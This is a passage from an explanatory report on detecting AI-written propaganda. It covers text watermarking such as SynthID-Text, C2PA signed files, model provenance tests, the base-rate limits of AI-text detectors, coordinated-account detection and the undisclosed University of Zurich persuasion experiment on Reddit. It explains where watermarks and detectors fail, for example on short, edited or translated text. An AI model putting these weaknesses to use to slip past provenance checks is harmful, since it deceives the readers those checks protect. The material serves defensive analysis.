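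California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text, so it would not affect a campaign that produced only written posts. It applies to providers with more than a million monthly users, who must put a hidden disclosure in their output and offer a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment moved its start date to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50.

### How a text watermark works

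A text watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice, so copying and pasting the text preserves it. The best documented example is SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbot. Dathathri, See and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024).

A language model writes one token at a time, and at many points several tokens would do equally well. SynthID-Text makes use of this freedom:

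1. A secret key and the last few tokens determine a score for every possible next token. In the simplest version the score is 0 or 1, and it looks random to anyone without the key.
2. The model draws several candidates for the next token, using its normal probabilities.
3. The candidates compete in pairs. The higher score wins, and chance decides a tie. The winners compete again with new scores until one token is left, and that token goes into the text.

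The detector uses the key to recompute the scores and averages them over the text. Ordinary text averages about 0.5, and watermarked text averages higher.

A version with one round and two candidates shows the arithmetic. If the two candidates are different tokens, the winner has a score of 1 three times out of four. If one token is so probable that the model draws it twice, the winner has a score of 1 only half the time, as in ordinary text. If the candidates are identical 60% of the time, the average score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6.

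The detector has to decide whether an average above 0.5 could be luck. For a text of $N$ tokens with an average score of $\bar{s}$, it can calculate

$$z = 2\sqrt{N}\,(\bar{s} - 0.5)$$

Only about 1% of ordinary texts have a $z$ above 2.33, so a detector with that threshold would wrongly flag 1% of them. It would catch these shares of the watermarked texts:

| Length | Typical *z* | Share caught |
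|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (a short post) | 1.4 | 18% |
| 200 tokens | 2.8 | 70% |
| 800 tokens (a news article) | 5.7 | over 99.9% |

The real system uses many more rounds and gets more evidence out of each token, so it should do better than this. But any watermark of this kind is harder to detect in short texts, and editing also weakens the evidence. If editing removes half of the tilt, a 200-token text is as hard to detect as an unedited 50-token text.

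Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text detected watermarked text better than comparable earlier methods. They also tested whether it made the writing worse, using nearly 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed between the two groups by about 0.02 percentage points or less, which could be due to chance. This is strong evidence that ordinary users don't mind the watermark, although they rate few responses. The question came up again when the EU rules took effect. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic had explained how it would mark Claude's text, and that experts rejected claims that watermarks degrade AI writing.

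According to Google's documentation, the watermark is weaker in factual answers, where the model has less choice of words, and the detector's confidence is much lower after the text is thoroughly rewritten or translated. Google also states that the system isn't designed to directly stop determined adversaries.

Private models are a more basic problem, because the software that picks each token also adds the watermark, and whoever runs the model controls that software. CopyCop's server in Moscow would produce watermarked articles only if its operators wanted it to.

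Watermarks could still help with operators who stay on hosted models. An investigator who suspects one group controls an account could test the account's posts together. Twenty watermarked posts of 50 tokens contain about as much evidence as one text of 1,000 tokens. The code doesn't require a watermark on a short post, but a single response containing a batch of posts could exceed 200 tokens, and the provider would then have to mark it. One of Rybar's prompts, for example, produced seven tweets.

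### Signed files and related models

Images and videos can carry a more informative mark, a signed record of the file's origin. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a standard for these records. The software that creates a picture records how it was made, calculates a short code from the picture's data, and signs both with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the picture afterwards, the code no longer matches its data.

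The record is stored in the file, so it suits pictures and videos better than text. Someone who pastes a paragraph into a social media post copies only the characters, not the record. Even pictures can lose their records when a platform saves a new copy. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that the EU code requires signatories to keep existing metadata where they can and to forbid their users from deliberately removing it, but platforms that haven't signed have made no such commitment.

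A valid signature shows who signed a file, but the contents can be false. Most genuine pictures have no signature, so a missing one shows very little. The standard could still be more useful than a text watermark against an operation like CopyCop, whose successful stories depended on videos and forged documents. If a commercial video generator was used to create a fake witness, the file might carry a record of that.

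Researchers can also compare models' parameters. A model trained from scratch starts with random parameters, while fine-tuning changes an existing model's parameters only slightly, so a fine-tuned model still resembles its parent. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues used this resemblance to test all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models, and correctly identified every related pair.

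That test needs both models' parameters. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that compares only the models' answers. It found 80 to 90% of the derived models, and 90 to 95% of the matches it reported were correct. The models tested had at most 4 billion parameters, half as many as the ones CopyCop probably used.

Such tests could settle whether CopyCop's model was a version of Llama 3, if investigators had a copy of it or enough access to query it. The tests wouldn't show who had trained it, why, or which articles it had generated.

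### Detectors and base rates

If a text has no watermark, a detector can judge only its style. Early detectors were poor. One that OpenAI released in January 2023 caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. OpenAI withdrew it less than six months later.

Commercial detectors have improved a great deal. Jabarian and Imas, two economists at the University of Chicago, compared several in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). On medium-length and long passages, the best detector, Pangram, missed about 1% or less of the AI text and wrongly flagged about 1% or less of the human text. Short passages were harder to classify. The comparison used text from ordinary prompted models, so it is less informative about models fine-tuned to sound like a particular community.

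Average error rates can also hide higher error rates for some groups of writers. Liang and colleagues, in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), gave seven detectors 91 English essays by people taking a language test, and on average the detectors classed 61% of them as AI-written. Newer detectors may have fixed this, but a platform looking for foreign propagandists should check, because the people it wrongly accuses could be immigrants writing in a second language.

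When targets are rare, even a very good detector can have a large share of false positives among the posts it flags. Suppose that 1% of posts are targets, and that the detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 posts, it flags 95 of the 100 targets and 99 of the other 9,900 posts. Only 95 of the 194 flagged posts, or 49%, are targets.

In general, the share of flags that are correct is

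$$\frac{b\,t}{b\,t + (1-b)\,f}$$

where $b$ is the share of posts that are targets (the base rate), $t$ is the share of targets the detector catches and $f$ is the share of other posts it wrongly flags.

| Targets among all posts | Targets caught | Other posts wrongly flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 1% | 49% |
| 1% | 95% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 26% | 9% | 3% |

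The last row uses the error rates of OpenAI's 2023 detector. Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few targets. With the first row's figures, a platform with ten million posts a day would flag 194,000 of them. Reviewing each for one minute would take about 400 moderators working eight hours a day.

Even a perfect detector of AI text couldn't distinguish a covert operation from the many honest people who use AI to write their posts. If models write 20% of all posts, including 1% from a covert operation, the detector would flag the whole 20%, and only one flagged post in 20 would come from the operation. A platform that removed every flagged post would mostly be punishing honest people for using a chatbot.

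### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich showed how hard it can be for readers to notice AI comments. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used fake accounts to post more than 1,700 AI-written comments on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum. They did not disclose the use of AI, which broke the forum's rules.

The team compared three versions of its system. One wrote a reply from the post alone. Another also received the poster's likely age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from their earlier posts. For the third, the team fine-tuned a model on past comments that had changed someone's mind. Posters mark such comments with a "delta", so the team could measure how often each version succeeded:

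| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised model | 18% |
| Model with the post alone | 17% |
| Fine-tuned model | 9% |
| Ordinary human users | 3% |

The fine-tuned model did about half as well as the ordinary one. It learned by imitating successful human comments, a method that added almost nothing in the UK experiments. It may have picked up the forum's style and lost the detailed arguments that an ordinary chatbot writes by default. Nobody trained a model on preference pairs here, so the result doesn't show whether that would have worked better.

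These figures come from a draft that the team decided not to publish after the outcry. The comparison with human users is also rough, because people choose which posts to answer and often write only a line or two. The comparison between the AI versions is more reliable, since the team assigned the versions to posts at random.

According to the draft, no user ever raised the possibility that the comments were AI-written. The forum's moderators found out after about four months, and only because the researchers told them. The users were attentive readers who had come to examine arguments, so casual readers elsewhere would probably do no better. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said that the company itself had detected many of the fake accounts, though not all of them.

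The moderators objected that the researchers had manipulated people who never agreed to take part. Some comments were written as if by a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The team also built profiles of users from their posting histories, and added the personalised arguments without going back to the university's ethics committee. In one prompt, the team falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

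The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting it, that asking for consent would have ruined the experiment, and that the public needed to know about the risk. The last point has some merit, since paid surveys can't show whether strangers would notice. But the team could have avoided much of the harm by testing persuasion without inventing a history of sexual assault. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

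Article 50 might not have required disclosure even if the team had done this in the EU in 2026. The AI Act excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and the Commission's guidelines apply this exclusion to a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. The guidelines leave the protection of participants to research ethics and data protection law.

### Looking at accounts instead of text

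A platform can look for signs that one group controls many accounts, whether people or models write the posts. Pacheco and colleagues describe a general method in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2021). They record something each account does, such as the pictures it shares or the times at which it posts, and link accounts whose records are unusually similar. Clusters of strongly linked accounts are candidates for investigation.

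Several of the operations exposed in 2026 left traces of this kind, though each type of trace can also have an innocent cause:

| Trace | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared hosting | LKM's news sites | Unrelated sites often rent space from the same company |
| Similar creation dates | Accounts that used the hashtag against Sanae Takaichi | A big news event can attract many new users |
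| Simultaneous posting | Near-identical articles on several LKM sites within three minutes | Newspapers publish the same agency story, and activists agree on a time to post |

The base-rate problem applies here too, but investigators can combine traces. Suppose 1% of accounts belong to an operation, and each trace is 20 times as common among those accounts as among others. The odds that an account belongs to the operation start at 1 to 99. One trace raises them to 20 to 99, or a probability of 17%. A second raises the probability to 80%, and a third to 99%.

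This assumes the traces are independent, which they often aren't. A legitimate newspaper chain, for example, could host its sites together and publish on all of them at once. A person still has to check who is behind the accounts before a platform removes them.

Training a model on preferences does not hide these traces, because a more persuasive post still comes from the same account on the same server. Looking for traces works less well against operations that need only a few accounts, and against those that pay real influencers or place articles in real newspapers. It also depends heavily on the platforms, because outside researchers can see when accounts post and sometimes when they were created, but only the platform can see which devices and internet addresses they use.
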